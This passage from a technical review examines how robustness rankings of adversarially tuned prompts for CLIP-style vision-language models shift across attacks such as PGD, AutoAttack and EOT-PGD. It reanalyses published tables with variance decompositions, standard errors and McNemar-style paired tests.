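Both rankings reverse. D moves ahead on the average because its six-point lead under the strong attack is large compared with the 30% attainable there. C moves ahead on the worst case because D falls further short of the best attainable result under the weak attack than C does under either attack.

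Dividing by $a_k^*$ reweights the attacks, giving more weight to those that are hard to resist. The dominance rule therefore still applies, and a defence that wins under every attack wins on both versions of the ratio.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows $a_k^*$. Dai and colleagues estimate it by adversarially training ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, against each attack and averaging three runs. A larger network can beat that reference and score above 100. An error in the reference can also change which defence ranks higher when two are close. In the example, D leads on the average ratio only if the best attainable accuracy under the strong attack is below 48%. If the reference models were poorly trained and the true figure is 50%, C should lead. For tuned prompts, a natural reference would be a prompt tuned against each attack on the same backbone, but this multiplies the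 compute needed for the evaluation.

Very low references make the ratio unstable. If the best attainable accuracy is 2%, one extra percentage point of accuracy adds 50 percentage points to the ratio. A defence that reaches 2% accuracy under that attack gets a perfect score, although an attacker would still succeed 98% of the time. The ratio measures how much room for improvement remains, not the share of images that survive. Its worst-case version also uses only the separate accuracy under each attack, so it does not reflect whether the attacks succeed on the same images. With the same reference for both attacks, A would beat B on this version, despite losing on the union.

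Scionis and colleagues normalise over perturbation budgets instead. They object to ranking defences at a single budget because the ranking changes with the budget. When they varied it, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in AutoAttack's $\ell_2$ ranking. For each image, they record the size of the smallest successful change found by any attack in a pool, which gives the union accuracy at every budget. They then divide the area under a defence's accuracy curve by the area for an imaginary defence that matches, on each image, the best result of any defence tested. Within a single distance measure, this divisor is the same for all defences, so their order depends only on the area under each defence's curve, which equals the average size of the smallest successful change.

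### Variance between and within attack families

None of these scores measures how unevenly a defence performs. The variance across attacks does:

$$V = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}(a_k-\bar a)^2.$$

If the attacks fall into families, with $m_g$ attacks and a mean accuracy of $\bar a_g$ in family $g$, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$V = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{m_g}{m}(\bar a_g-\bar a)^2}_{\text{between families}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_g\sum_{k\in g}(a_k-\bar a_g)^2}_{\text{within families}}.$$

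This follows from writing each deviation $a_k-\bar a$ as $(a_k-\bar a_g)+(\bar a_g-\bar a)$ and summing the squares. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a family's mean add up to zero. A large between-family part means that robustness depends on the attack family, while a large within-family part means that attacks in the same family have very different effects, so the family's average represents them poorly.

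The split of variance within and between families, like the spread, depends on how the attacks are grouped. For the CIFAR-10 defence that FAB failed to break at all, the variance across AutoAttack's four components is 487 squared points, or a standard deviation of 22 points. If the three gradient-based attacks form one family and Square another, 35% of the variance lies between families. Grouping the attacks by objective instead puts APGD with the DLR loss in the same family as Square, because both target the margin between classes. The other two attacks then each form their own family, and 96% of the variance lies between families.

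Adding a near-copy of an attack also changes the variance. For defence C, the variance falls from 400 with the original two attacks to 356 with the copy added, although C's robustness is no more even across attacks than before.

Low variance across attacks does not by itself make a defence good, since a classifier that always fails has zero accuracy under every attack and therefore zero variance. Variance can also increase when a defence improves against one attack. If its accuracy under two attacks goes from 20% and 20% to 20% and 50%, the mean rises from 20% to 35%, but the variance rises from 0 to 225. Variance also does not measure how much the failures under different attacks overlap. Defences A and B both have zero variance, but their union accuracies are 60% and 75%.

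Weak defences also cannot vary as much in accuracy across attacks. Accuracies between 0 and 1 with a mean of $\bar a$ have a variance of at most $\bar a(1-\bar a)$, so the standard deviation is at most 22 points when the mean is 5% and 49 points when it is 40%. Comparing variances is therefore most informative when the defences have similar means.

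## Experiments that test one set of tuned prompts with several attacks

Li and colleagues trained APT's prompts against PGD, and also tested them with TPGD, CW and AutoAttack to check that their robustness was not specific to PGD. They used a budget of 4/255, a TeCoA backbone and the prompts tuned on the largest training sets. The figures are percentages averaged over 11 datasets.

| Prompt | No attack | PGD | TPGD | CW | AutoAttack |
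|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered | 32.98 | 10.34 | 23.34 | 10.02 | 8.55 |
| APT, shared context | 54.95 | 24.76 | 39.40 | 22.17 | 19.69 |
| APT, class-specific contexts | 59.43 | 27.05 | 42.80 | 24.69 | 22.47 |

The three prompts rank in the same order under every attack, so class-specific contexts lead on any weighted mean and on the lowest single-attack accuracy, which is the AutoAttack score in every row. The table doesn't strictly determine the ranking under the union of all four attacks. But AutoAttack's score is already a union over its component attacks, and PGD and CW optimise nearly the same objectives as those components, so adding them would probably lower the score only a little.

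This agreement is between averages over datasets. Under PGD, class-specific contexts beat the shared context on Flowers102 and lost to it on ImageNet, whatever the amount of training data. Li and colleagues do not break down the results by dataset for the other three attacks. They also used only 5,000 ImageNet images for AutoAttack, but this matters much less because it adds a standard error of about half a point on ImageNet, or 0.04 points on the average over 11 datasets.

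### How much the summary depends on TPGD

Li and colleagues list the four results without combining them. The results have the following means and population standard deviations, first with all four attacks and then without TPGD.

| Prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio | Mean without TPGD | Standard deviation without TPGD | Ratio without TPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered | 13.1 | 6.0 | 0.46 | 9.6 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
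| APT, shared context | 26.5 | 7.7 | 0.29 | 22.2 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| APT, class-specific contexts | 29.3 | 8.0 | 0.27 | 24.7 | 1.9 | 0.08 |

The hand-engineered prompt has the most even robustness of the three when spread is measured in percentage points, but the least even when spread is measured relative to the mean. Its low accuracy explains both results, since a prompt that rarely succeeds has few points to lose between one attack and the next. The ratios could therefore support a claim that tuning makes robustness more even across attacks, while the standard deviations could support the opposite claim.

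Neither argument would be strong, because nearly all the spread comes from one weak attack, TPGD. For the shared context, the variance is 58.6 squared points, and about 95% of it comes from the difference between TPGD and the other three attacks. Without TPGD, the standard deviation falls from 7.7 to 2.1 points and the three ratios become almost equal.

TPGD also adds little information about the prompts. Accuracy under TPGD is 71% of clean accuracy for the hand-engineered prompt and 72% for both versions of APT. Under PGD, the figures are 31% for the hand-engineered prompt and 45% or 46% for the tuned ones. TPGD accuracy is therefore nearly proportional to clean accuracy in this experiment, and including it in the mean raises the scores of prompts that are accurate on clean images.

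AutoAttack's overlap with PGD and CW biases the mean in the other direction, because it counts the same kinds of attack twice. If an evaluator uses AutoAttack to represent all three and averages it with TPGD, the shared context scores 29.5%, compared with 26.5% on all four attacks, 22.2% without TPGD, and 19.7% on AutoAttack alone. The ranking is the same in each case, but the shared context's score varies by almost ten points.

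### Whether APT's gain is specific to PGD

The table does contain a small sign that the tuned prompts fit their training loss, because they seem to lose somewhat more than the hand-engineered prompt when the attack switches from cross-entropy to a margin loss. From PGD to CW, the score falls by 0.3 points (3% of the PGD score) for the hand-engineered prompt, 2.6 points (10%) for the shared context and 2.4 points (9%) for the class-specific contexts.

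The shared context still leads the hand-engineered prompt by 14.4 points under PGD, 12.2 under CW and 11.1 under AutoAttack, so about three quarters of the PGD lead remains under AutoAttack, the hardest test. Li and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes neither from overfitting to one attack nor from masked gradients, and the figures support this for most of the gain.

### Prompts on the image side

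Most later methods put learnable vectors into the image encoder as well as the text encoder. The vectors in the image encoder can limit how far an attack moves the image's representation, so these methods work on ordinary CLIP, where APT fails.

*Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces FAP, which inserts two learnable vectors into each of the first nine layers of both encoders and computes the text-side vectors from the image-side ones. One part of its training loss rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The other part keeps the class probabilities for clean and attacked images close together while pushing apart the vectors that represent the two images. According to Zhou and colleagues, pushing these vectors apart stops the model from lowering its loss by making the training attacks harmlessly small.

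Zhou and colleagues compared FAP with three simpler designs. AdvVP learns only image-side prompts, AdvVLP learns separate prompts on both sides, and AdvMaPLe computes its image-side prompts from its text-side ones. They also trained AdvVLP's prompts with FAP's loss. All used CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, which divides an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The main tests used PGD with 100 steps. A further test used what they call Auto-Attack, which included only the two APGD attacks. For this test, they tuned the prompts on ImageNet and measured accuracy on 11 datasets, ten of which were not used for tuning. The last column below gives the average without EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset.

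| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 1/255 without EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 12.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| AdvVLP | 17.0 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.2 |
| AdvMaPLe | 17.4 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 18.8 |
| FAP | 17.4 | 14.5 | 10.2 | 19.0 |
| AdvVLP with FAP's loss | 17.8 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 18.3 |

At the smallest budget, FAP leads AdvMaPLe by about 0.02 points, which is too small a gap to show which method is better. Zhou and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds, and in another of their tests FAP's average robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about two points.

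AdvVLP with FAP's loss ranks first at all three budgets, but without EuroSAT, plain FAP leads at every budget. The choice of datasets can therefore change the ranking of defences even when the attacks stay the same. On EuroSAT, AdvVLP with FAP's loss scores 12.7% at 1/255 and still 9.1% at 4/255, while the other methods fall below 1%. EuroSAT has ten classes, so these scores are close to what a classifier would get by giving nearly every image the same label. Such a classifier is hard to attack because its output barely depends on the image. This may or may not be what happened here.

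The stronger attack also narrows FAP's lead over AdvVP from 12 points to 5. On the ten unseen datasets, with 16 training images per class, Zhou and colleagues report accuracies of 25.1% for FAP and 13.0% for AdvVP under PGD, and 17.8% and 12.7% under their two-part Auto-Attack. The comparison is approximate, because the clean accuracies in different tables do not quite match and the prompts may come from separate training runs.

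### When the lead grows under AutoAttack

In *NAP-Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the stronger attack had the opposite effect. The method puts learnable prompts into all 12 layers of both encoders and adds small networks called TokenRefiners. An encoder represents each image patch or piece of text as a vector, called a token. The refiner adds a learned correction to each token, meant to undo the distortion an attack causes before it spreads through the remaining layers.

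Zhang and colleagues tuned on 16 images per class from each dataset and attacked with PGD and AutoAttack at 1/255. They also ran M-Attack, a black-box attack that does not use the defended model's gradients, at 8/255. The comparison includes APD, which trains prompts to imitate a teacher model trained only on clean images, and three extensions of AdvPT that Zhang and colleagues built. The V version has prompts only on the image side, VLI has independent prompts on the image and text sides, and VLJ links the prompts on the two sides. B/16 and B/32 are ordinary CLIP image encoders with patches of 16 and 32 pixels.

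| Defence | PGD, B/16 | AutoAttack, B/16 | M-Attack, B/16 | PGD, B/32 | AutoAttack, B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| AdvPT | 4.4 | 0.1 | 31.1 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| AdvPT-V | 21.0 | 16.4 | 39.4 | 20.7 | 10.4 |
| AdvPT-VLI | 20.5 | 16.6 | 41.9 | 20.1 | 9.9 |
| AdvPT-VLJ | 19.0 | 10.7 | 42.4 | 20.4 | 10.7 |
| FAP | 37.8 | 16.1 | 41.0 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| APD | 40.7 | 13.6 | 38.6 | 35.1 | 11.7 |
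| NAP-Tuning | 49.9 | 48.9 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 44.0 |

NAP-Tuning has the highest score in every column. Its lead over the best competitor under AutoAttack, as reported in the abstract, is 32.3 points on B/16 and 31.3 on B/32. Under PGD the lead is 9.2 points on both encoders, so the apparent advantage is more than three times as large under AutoAttack. NAP-Tuning loses about one point between PGD and AutoAttack, while FAP and APD lose between 22 and 27.

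Below first place, the order on B/16 depends on the attack. Among the older methods, APD is best under PGD, AdvPT-VLI under AutoAttack and AdvPT-VLJ under M-Attack. The AutoAttack scores of AdvPT-VLI, AdvPT-V and FAP are within half a point of each other, so their exact order means little. APD's fall from first under PGD to fourth under AutoAttack is more substantial, from 20 points ahead of AdvPT-VLI to 3 points behind. On B/32, by contrast, FAP is first and APD second among the older methods under both attacks.

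A mean would hide most of this. Over PGD and AutoAttack on B/16, APD averages 27.2% and AdvPT-VLI 18.6%, but APD's two results are 27 points apart and AdvPT-VLI's only 4. AdvPT-VLI's worse result is therefore better than APD's, which makes it the safer choice against someone who can run both attacks.

The fall for FAP and APD is surprisingly large, since APT lost only about five points between the same two kinds of attack at four times the budget. On Flowers102, FAP with the B/32 encoder drops from 69.7% under PGD to 16.7% under AutoAttack. Such a gap suggests that PGD was a poor test of these prompts, perhaps because they had adapted to a weak training attack. Zhou and colleagues trained FAP with only two PGD steps, whereas NAP-Tuning uses five.

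### Fitting the attack or the classes

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, describe a related failure that appears with PGD alone. They tuned prompts on some of the Caltech101 classes and tracked the loss on test images attacked at a budget of 4/255. As training went on, the loss stayed stable for the classes used in tuning but rose for the remaining classes. The gap between the loss on attacked and clean images also grew, so the prompts were losing robustness on those classes and not just accuracy.

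Chen and colleagues blame shortcuts, meaning features that separate the training classes under attack but have little to do with what the images show. They illustrate this with an artificial two-class problem in which each example has a meaningful feature and a shortcut feature. The shortcut separates the training classes by twice the distance that the meaningful feature does, and adversarial tuning relies mainly on the shortcut. When the test data reverse the shortcut's relation to the classes and leave the meaningful feature unchanged, robust accuracy drops to zero.

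ADAPT trains a pool of decoy prompts alongside the prompt it will use. The decoys learn to classify attacked images while staying far from ordinary text descriptions such as "a photo of a dog", which encourages them to learn shortcuts. Another loss keeps the real prompt's average text vector at right angles to that of the current decoy. ADAPT discards the decoys at test time, so classification takes no more computation than with APT.

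Chen and colleagues suggest, as part of their explanation, that the model learns to recognise the perturbation patterns a particular attack produces on the training classes. If so, prompts should also do worse when the classes stay the same and the attack changes, as FAP and APD do in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Testing on new classes under the same attack gives weaker evidence, because new classes change both the patterns and what the classifier has to recognise. Zhou and colleagues found that FAP's robust accuracy under PGD was 38.1% on classes used in tuning and 21.9% on others, but either change could have caused this gap.

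### Whether the attack reaches the added modules

A defence may score nearly the same under every attack because it is robust, or because all the attacks share the same flaw. The second possibility is serious for methods that add networks to CLIP. An attacker who computes gradients through the original encoders alone is attacking a different classifier from the one in use, and switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss does not fix this.

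Zhang and colleagues give their attacker both encoders and the text prompts, and they define the training attack on the whole model. They don't say explicitly whether the test attacks differentiate through the TokenRefiners, but another of their experiments suggests that PGD does. They varied the PGD budget on one dataset, identifiable as Flowers102 by its matching clean accuracy. NAP-Tuning's accuracy fell from 86.5% at 1/255 to 67.0% at 2/255, 17.1% at 4/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. M-Attack, a black-box attack, left accuracy at 76.5% on the same dataset at 8/255. Since PGD almost always succeeds at a budget where M-Attack mostly fails, it probably has useful gradients. This evidence is indirect and concerns only PGD. It doesn't show that all of AutoAttack works properly against the refiners, so the one-point gap still needs a test designed for this defence.

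The defence in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), called CLBP, is a harder case. The paper does state that its attacker has access to every component. CLBP uses one small network to turn the vectors of ordinary text prompts into image-side prompts. A second network then adjusts the text prompts to fit the resulting image vector. CLBP repeats this for 32 randomly altered versions, or views, of the input and combines the answers, giving more weight to views that agree.

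Gradients can pass through both networks, both encoders and the weighting of the views, but the views are random, so an attacker who computes a gradient from one set may find a change that fails on the next. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients from several random draws at each step. Liu and colleagues tried this on the texture dataset DTD and on Caltech101. The table gives their results with the B/32 encoder at 1/255, for prompts tuned on ImageNet and for prompts tuned on 16 images per class from the test dataset. FAP's PGD results come from the same paper.

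| Defence and attack | DTD, tuned on ImageNet | DTD, tuned on DTD | Caltech101, tuned on ImageNet | Caltech101, tuned on Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLBP, PGD | 39.0 | 57.6 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| CLBP, EOT-PGD, one draw | 34.3 | 22.9 | 79.6 | 68.6 |
| CLBP, EOT-PGD, four draws | 28.7 | 19.3 | 73.1 | 60.4 |
| FAP, PGD | 16.5 | 31.3 | 66.1 | 67.3 |

CLBP stays well ahead of FAP even under the strongest attack here when the prompts are tuned on ImageNet, but not when they are tuned on the test dataset. In the latter case, CLBP leads FAP under PGD by 26 points on DTD and 25 on Caltech101. Under EOT-PGD with four draws, however, CLBP scores 12 points lower on DTD and 7 points lower on Caltech101 than FAP does under PGD. This comparison is fair because FAP uses no random views, so averaging over draws would not change PGD against it. FAP might lose more under AutoAttack, as it did in Zhang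 and colleagues' experiment, so these results don't show that FAP is the stronger defence overall.

The ranking of CLBP's two versions also depends on the attack. Tuning on DTD instead of ImageNet raises accuracy by 19 points under PGD and lowers it by 9 under EOT-PGD with four draws. The same reversal occurs on Caltech101. This reversal is much larger than any among the closely ranked methods in Zhou and colleagues' tables.

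Liu and colleagues do not explain why accuracy falls with a single draw. With one draw there is nothing to average, so EOT-PGD should be the same as ordinary PGD and give a similar score, but accuracy on DTD drops from 57.6% to 22.9% for the version tuned on that dataset. Liu and colleagues note that they did not fix the random seed during the backward pass in the EOT test, which suggests that the main test handled the random views differently. Until someone explains the difference, the lower figures are safer to use.

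Two further experiments suggest that CLBP's random views weaken PGD. Liu and colleagues restarted PGD from several random points. With eight restarts instead of one, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 37.8% on DTD and from 85.2% to 54.9% on Oxford Pets. Mądry and colleagues had found that restarts ended at very similar losses for a classifier without randomness, so falls of about 20 and 30 points suggest that one run of PGD is too weak here. Liu and colleagues also varied the number of views at a budget of 4/255. The DTD model scored 10.3% with one view, 47.2% with four and 47.3% with 32. At that budget, most of the measured robustness appears only when CLBP combines several random views, which is the part of the defence that ordinary PGD attacks least effectively.

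Changing the attack's loss does not reveal any of this. For the version tuned on ImageNet, accuracy on DTD is 38.95% under PGD, 38.83% under CW and 38.95% under a two-part AutoAttack. The standard deviation of these three is 0.06 points, so robustness looks almost perfectly even. Adding EOT-PGD as a fourth attack raises the standard deviation to 4.4 points, so replacing one of the three with EOT-PGD would have been far more informative than using all three.

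Liu and colleagues, however, argue that CLBP's gain is not an artefact of obfuscated gradients, because CLBP stays ahead of R-TPT, another defence that combines random views, under EOT-PGD. But R-TPT has the same weakness, so beating it doesn't show how much of CLBP's PGD score reflected real robustness. When EOT-PGD uses four draws, CLBP also leads R-TPT by only two points on DTD and three on Caltech101 for prompts tuned on the test dataset. Four draws may still be too few, because accuracy fell from one draw to four in every case, and Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they adapted AutoAttack to random defences.

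### What "AutoAttack" contains

The standard AutoAttack has four parts, and its software also offers a "plus" version with six. Papers on tuned prompts also use the name for shorter suites, or do not list the parts. The results below are averages over 11 datasets unless the table names a dataset.

| Work | Image encoder | Prompts tuned on | Parts of "AutoAttack" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, APT | B/32, TeCoA | Each test dataset, all training images (ImageNet: 100 per class) | Not listed | 19.7% and 22.5% at 4/255 |
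| Zhou and colleagues, FAP | B/32, ordinary | ImageNet, 16 images per class | Two APGD attacks | 17.4% at 1/255, 10.2% at 4/255 |
| Zhang and colleagues, NAP-Tuning | B/16 and B/32, ordinary | Each test dataset, 16 images per class | Not listed | 48.9% and 44.0% at 1/255 |
| Liu and colleagues, CLBP | B/32, ordinary | ImageNet | Two APGD attacks | 78.6% on Oxford Pets and 39.0% on DTD at 1/255 |

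Zhou and colleagues justify the two-part version of AutoAttack on the grounds that adversarial prompt tuning does not rely on obfuscated gradients. This assumption is reasonable for FAP, which has no random or non-differentiable steps, but they left out Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that tests it. Liu and colleagues used the same two attacks on CLBP, where the assumption is much less safe.

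Leaving out parts of AutoAttack can raise the score but not lower it. The size of the increase depends on the defence. In Croce and Hein's tables, Square broke one defence far more often than either APGD attack did. The version of each attack matters too. Standard AutoAttack uses the targeted form of its DLR attack, but Zhou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the name APGD-DLR, which in the software refers to the untargeted form.

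Zhou and colleagues report an "AutoAttack" score of 17.4% for FAP at 1/255 on the B/32 encoder, while Zhang and colleagues report 12.7%. Zhang and colleagues' prompts had the easier task because they were tuned on images from each test dataset, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested theirs on unseen datasets. This seems to help under PGD, where Zhang and colleagues' prompts score 35.7% against 25.1% for Zhou and colleagues'. The order may flip under AutoAttack because Zhang and colleagues used a fuller attack suite. Differences in training could also explain it, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

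Comparing methods is even riskier. At 4/255, APT's shared context scores 19.7% and FAP 10.2%, but APT had a robust encoder and training images from every test dataset. Even the hand-engineered prompt reached 8.6% on that encoder. Li and colleagues also tested a shared context tuned only on ImageNet, which averaged 12.1% under PGD. If AutoAttack lowered that by a fifth, as it did for the prompts tuned on each dataset, APT would score roughly 9.7%, slightly below FAP.

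Some tables mix results from different papers. In Liu and colleagues' AutoAttack comparison, FAP scores 30.19% on Oxford Pets and 14.29% on DTD at 1/255, the same figures that Zhou and colleagues had published for prompts tuned on ImageNet. The scores for AdvVP, AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe also match. According to the table's caption, the prompts were tuned on 16 images per class, but CLBP's clean accuracies match those of the version tuned on ImageNet. The comparison is therefore more even than the caption suggests, because all the prompts were tuned on ImageNet. However, the version of CLBP tuned on the test dataset, which lost most under EOT-PGD, has no AutoAttack result.

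## Reanalysis of published tables: does the order of defences change with the attack?

The three prompts in Li and colleagues' four-attack test kept the same order under every attack, but at least two points separated each from the next. The order is more likely to change between defences of nearly equal strength. *MoAPT* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares such a pair under PGD and AutoAttack and reports results for each of 11 datasets.

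Their method learns several text prompts where APT learns one. A small network called a router reads the vector of the incoming image $x$ and gives each of the $K$ prompts a weight $w_k(x)$. The vector for class $j$ is then the weighted mixture

$$\bar g_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, g\big(t_j^{(k)}\big),$$

and classification then proceeds as usual. $K$ is 8 for most datasets and 3 for ImageNet, SUN397 and Stanford Cars, where computing resources ran short. Zhao and colleagues argue that a single prompt cannot align well with the attacked images that different attacks produce. They called the method AMPT in May 2025 and renamed it MoAPT in a December revision. The results below come from the May version and keep its name, AMPT.

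The backbone, budget and PGD settings are the same as in Li and colleagues' tests, and AutoAttack has all four parts.

### Where the winner changes

With 16 training images per class and a shared context, APT and AMPT have the following robust accuracies, in percent.

| Dataset | APT, PGD | AMPT, PGD | APT, AutoAttack | AMPT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 12.27 | 12.38 | 7.88 | 7.84 |
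| Caltech101 | 56.75 | 57.69 | 53.43 | 55.05 |
| Oxford Pets | 19.98 | 20.69 | 13.46 | 13.27 |
| Flowers102 | 37.52 | 37.79 | 32.20 | 32.28 |
| Stanford Cars | 7.70 | 9.29 | 3.37 | 5.07 |
| FGVCAircraft | 6.15 | 6.63 | 2.64 | 2.52 |
| DTD | 21.51 | 22.99 | 18.91 | 20.04 |
| SUN397 | 10.94 | 11.08 | 6.88 | 7.75 |
| Food101 | 7.90 | 8.46 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| EuroSAT | 25.54 | 24.72 | 16.68 | 19.35 |
| UCF101 | 16.55 | 18.61 | 12.74 | 14.14 |
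| Average | 20.26 | 20.94 | 15.67 | 16.54 |

AMPT has the higher average accuracy across the 11 datasets under both PGD and AutoAttack, but the better defence changes with the attack on four of them. On ImageNet, Oxford Pets and FGVCAircraft, AMPT is better under PGD and APT is better under AutoAttack. On EuroSAT, APT is better under PGD and AMPT is better under AutoAttack. Averaging each dataset's two scores hides these changes, because AMPT then leads on all 11. Ranking by the lower of the two scores, which is always the AutoAttack score here, puts APT ahead on ImageNet, Oxford Pets and FGVCAircraft.

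Zhao and colleagues compare the two methods in three other settings, and their order by average stays the same in all three. The figures below are AMPT's leads in percentage points.

| Setting | Datasets | Lead under PGD | Lead under AutoAttack | Winner changes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared context, 16 images per class | 11 | 0.68 | 0.87 | ImageNet, Oxford Pets, FGVCAircraft, EuroSAT |
| Shared context, full training data | 11 | 2.16 | 1.58 | FGVCAircraft |
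| Class-specific contexts, full training data | 11 | 0.27 | 0.23 | FGVCAircraft |
| Shared context, tuned on Caltech101 and tested elsewhere | 9 | 1.50 | 1.48 | DTD |

In total, the order changes in seven of the 42 comparisons, not counting a tie on Food101 under PGD that AutoAttack breaks. Three of the seven changes are on FGVCAircraft, a dataset of aircraft images, where AMPT leads APT by 10 to 17 images under PGD and trails it by four or five under AutoAttack. These three results are not independent because they share the same test images, and a tie under AutoAttack would fit them as well as a small lead for APT. Still, AMPT's advantage under PGD does seem to disappear under AutoAttack, the stronger attack.

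In the last setting, most of AMPT's average lead comes from EuroSAT. Without that dataset, the lead falls from about 1.5 points to between 0.4 and 0.5. On EuroSAT, AMPT scores about 10.6% under either attack and 11.4% on clean images, while APT scores about 1% under attack. As with AdvVLP trained on FAP's loss, AMPT's scores may mean only that the classifier gives nearly every image the same label.

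### How many images decide the order

A robust accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ test images has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

which is roughly how far the score would move with a different random sample of $n$ images from the same source. For the gap between two defences, treating their results as independent gives

$$\mathrm{SE}(a_1-a_2) = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(a_1)^2+\mathrm{SE}(a_2)^2}.$$

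The standard errors below come from applying the formula to the four datasets where the winner changes in the 16-image setting. A positive gap means that AMPT leads. The test-set sizes are those of the standard splits. At these sizes, the percentages for Oxford Pets and FGVCAircraft all correspond to whole numbers of images.

| Dataset | Test images | Gap under PGD | Standard error | Gap under AutoAttack | Standard error |
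|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 (AutoAttack: 5,000) | +0.11 (55 images) | 0.21 | −0.04 (2 images) | 0.54 |
| Oxford Pets | 3,669 | +0.71 (26 images) | 0.94 | −0.19 (7 images) | 0.79 |
| FGVCAircraft | 3,333 | +0.48 (16 images) | 0.60 | −0.12 (4 images) | 0.39 |
| EuroSAT | 8,100 | −0.82 (67 images) | 0.68 | +2.67 (216 images) | 0.60 |

Seven of the eight gaps are smaller than 1.3 standard errors. Only AMPT's lead on EuroSAT under AutoAttack is clear, at more than four standard errors. A real change of order would require a clear lead for one defence under PGD and for the other under AutoAttack, and by this measure none of the four datasets shows one.

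On ImageNet, the PGD and AutoAttack gaps between AMPT and APT were measured on different sets of images, because Zhao and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, used only 5,000 images for AutoAttack. Even under PGD alone, AMPT could easily score higher on all 50,000 images and APT on 5,000 of them, since the PGD gap is a fifth of the standard error for the smaller set.

Equally good defences also change order often. If the true gap is zero under both attacks, sampling error alone determines the sign of each measured gap. When the two errors are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the signs differ with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$. For a correlation of 0.5 this is one third, or between three and four datasets out of 11. Four changes are therefore not evidence that AutoAttack and PGD favour different kinds of prompt.

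The average is much less sensitive to the choice of test images. AMPT's average lead is 0.68 points under PGD and 0.87 under AutoAttack. Combining the errors of all 11 datasets gives standard errors of 0.27 and 0.26 points, so the leads are 2.5 and 3.4 times their standard errors.

### Comparing the two defences image by image

Assuming independence usually makes these standard errors too large. APT and AMPT are tested on the same images with the same backbone, and an image that one classifies correctly under attack is more likely to be classified correctly by the other. Images on which they agree do not contribute to the gap between them.

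Let $b$ be the number of images that only AMPT classifies correctly under a given attack, and $c$ the number that only APT does. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the defences are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so $b$ follows a binomial distribution with $b+c$ trials and probability one half. When the counts are large, the difference is significant at the 5% level if $|b-c|/\sqrt{b+c}$ exceeds 1.96.

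A table of accuracies gives $b-c$ but not $b+c$. For some datasets the difference alone is enough to rule out significance. APT's lead on ImageNet under AutoAttack is two images, and even if these were the only disagreements, the two-sided p-value would be 0.5. For the difference of four images on FGVCAircraft, the smallest possible p-value is 0.125. The difference of seven on Oxford Pets could be significant, but only if the two defences disagreed on no more than nine of the 3,669 images, which is very unlikely for separately trained prompts.

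On EuroSAT, the leading defence changes with the attack. Under AutoAttack, APT classifies 1,351 images correctly and AMPT 1,567, so they disagree on at most 2,918. Even with that many disagreements, the test statistic is 4.0, so AMPT's lead is significant however much the two sets of images overlap. Under PGD, APT leads by 67 images (2,069 to 2,002), and the statistic can be anywhere from 1.05 to 8.2. It exceeds 1.96 if the defences disagree on fewer than about 1,170 images, which means they share at least 1,450 or so of the roughly 2,000 that each gets right. That much overlap is plausible for two prompts on one encoder, so the change of order may be real for these particular prompts. The counts $b$ and $c$ are needed to determine whether it is.

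### Variation between training runs

A paired test treats the trained prompts as fixed, so it does not show whether AMPT would beat APT again after training with another random seed or another 16 images per class. Zhao and colleagues give one result per method, dataset and attack, with no range over repeated runs, so the variation between training runs has to be estimated from other data.

An indirect estimate suggests that robust accuracy varies little between runs. Li and colleagues trained APT with the class name at the front, in the middle and at the end of the prompt, and found no significant difference. If position has no effect, the three versions can be treated as repeated runs. Their average robust accuracies were 20.04%, 20.16% and 20.19% with a shared context, and between 20.56% and 20.68% with class-specific contexts. AMPT's average lead of 0.68 points is more than four times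 the larger of these ranges, 0.15 points. However, the ranges don't include variation from the choice of training images, because Li and colleagues drew one set of images and used it for every method.

Zhao and colleagues' results for AMPT on Caltech101 suggest larger variation. AMPT scores 57.69% under PGD in the main comparison but 60.12% in a separate test of its components, with 16 images per class, eight prompts and the router in both cases. The gap of 60 test images is more than twice AMPT's lead over APT on this dataset. Zhao and colleagues say the component test used class-specific contexts, which could explain the gap. But the single-prompt baseline in that test has exactly the same clean accuracy (86.29%) and robust accuracy (56.75%) as APT with a shared context in the main table. If both AMPT results also used a shared context, training variation or an unreported change in settings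 changed robust accuracy by more than two points on this dataset.

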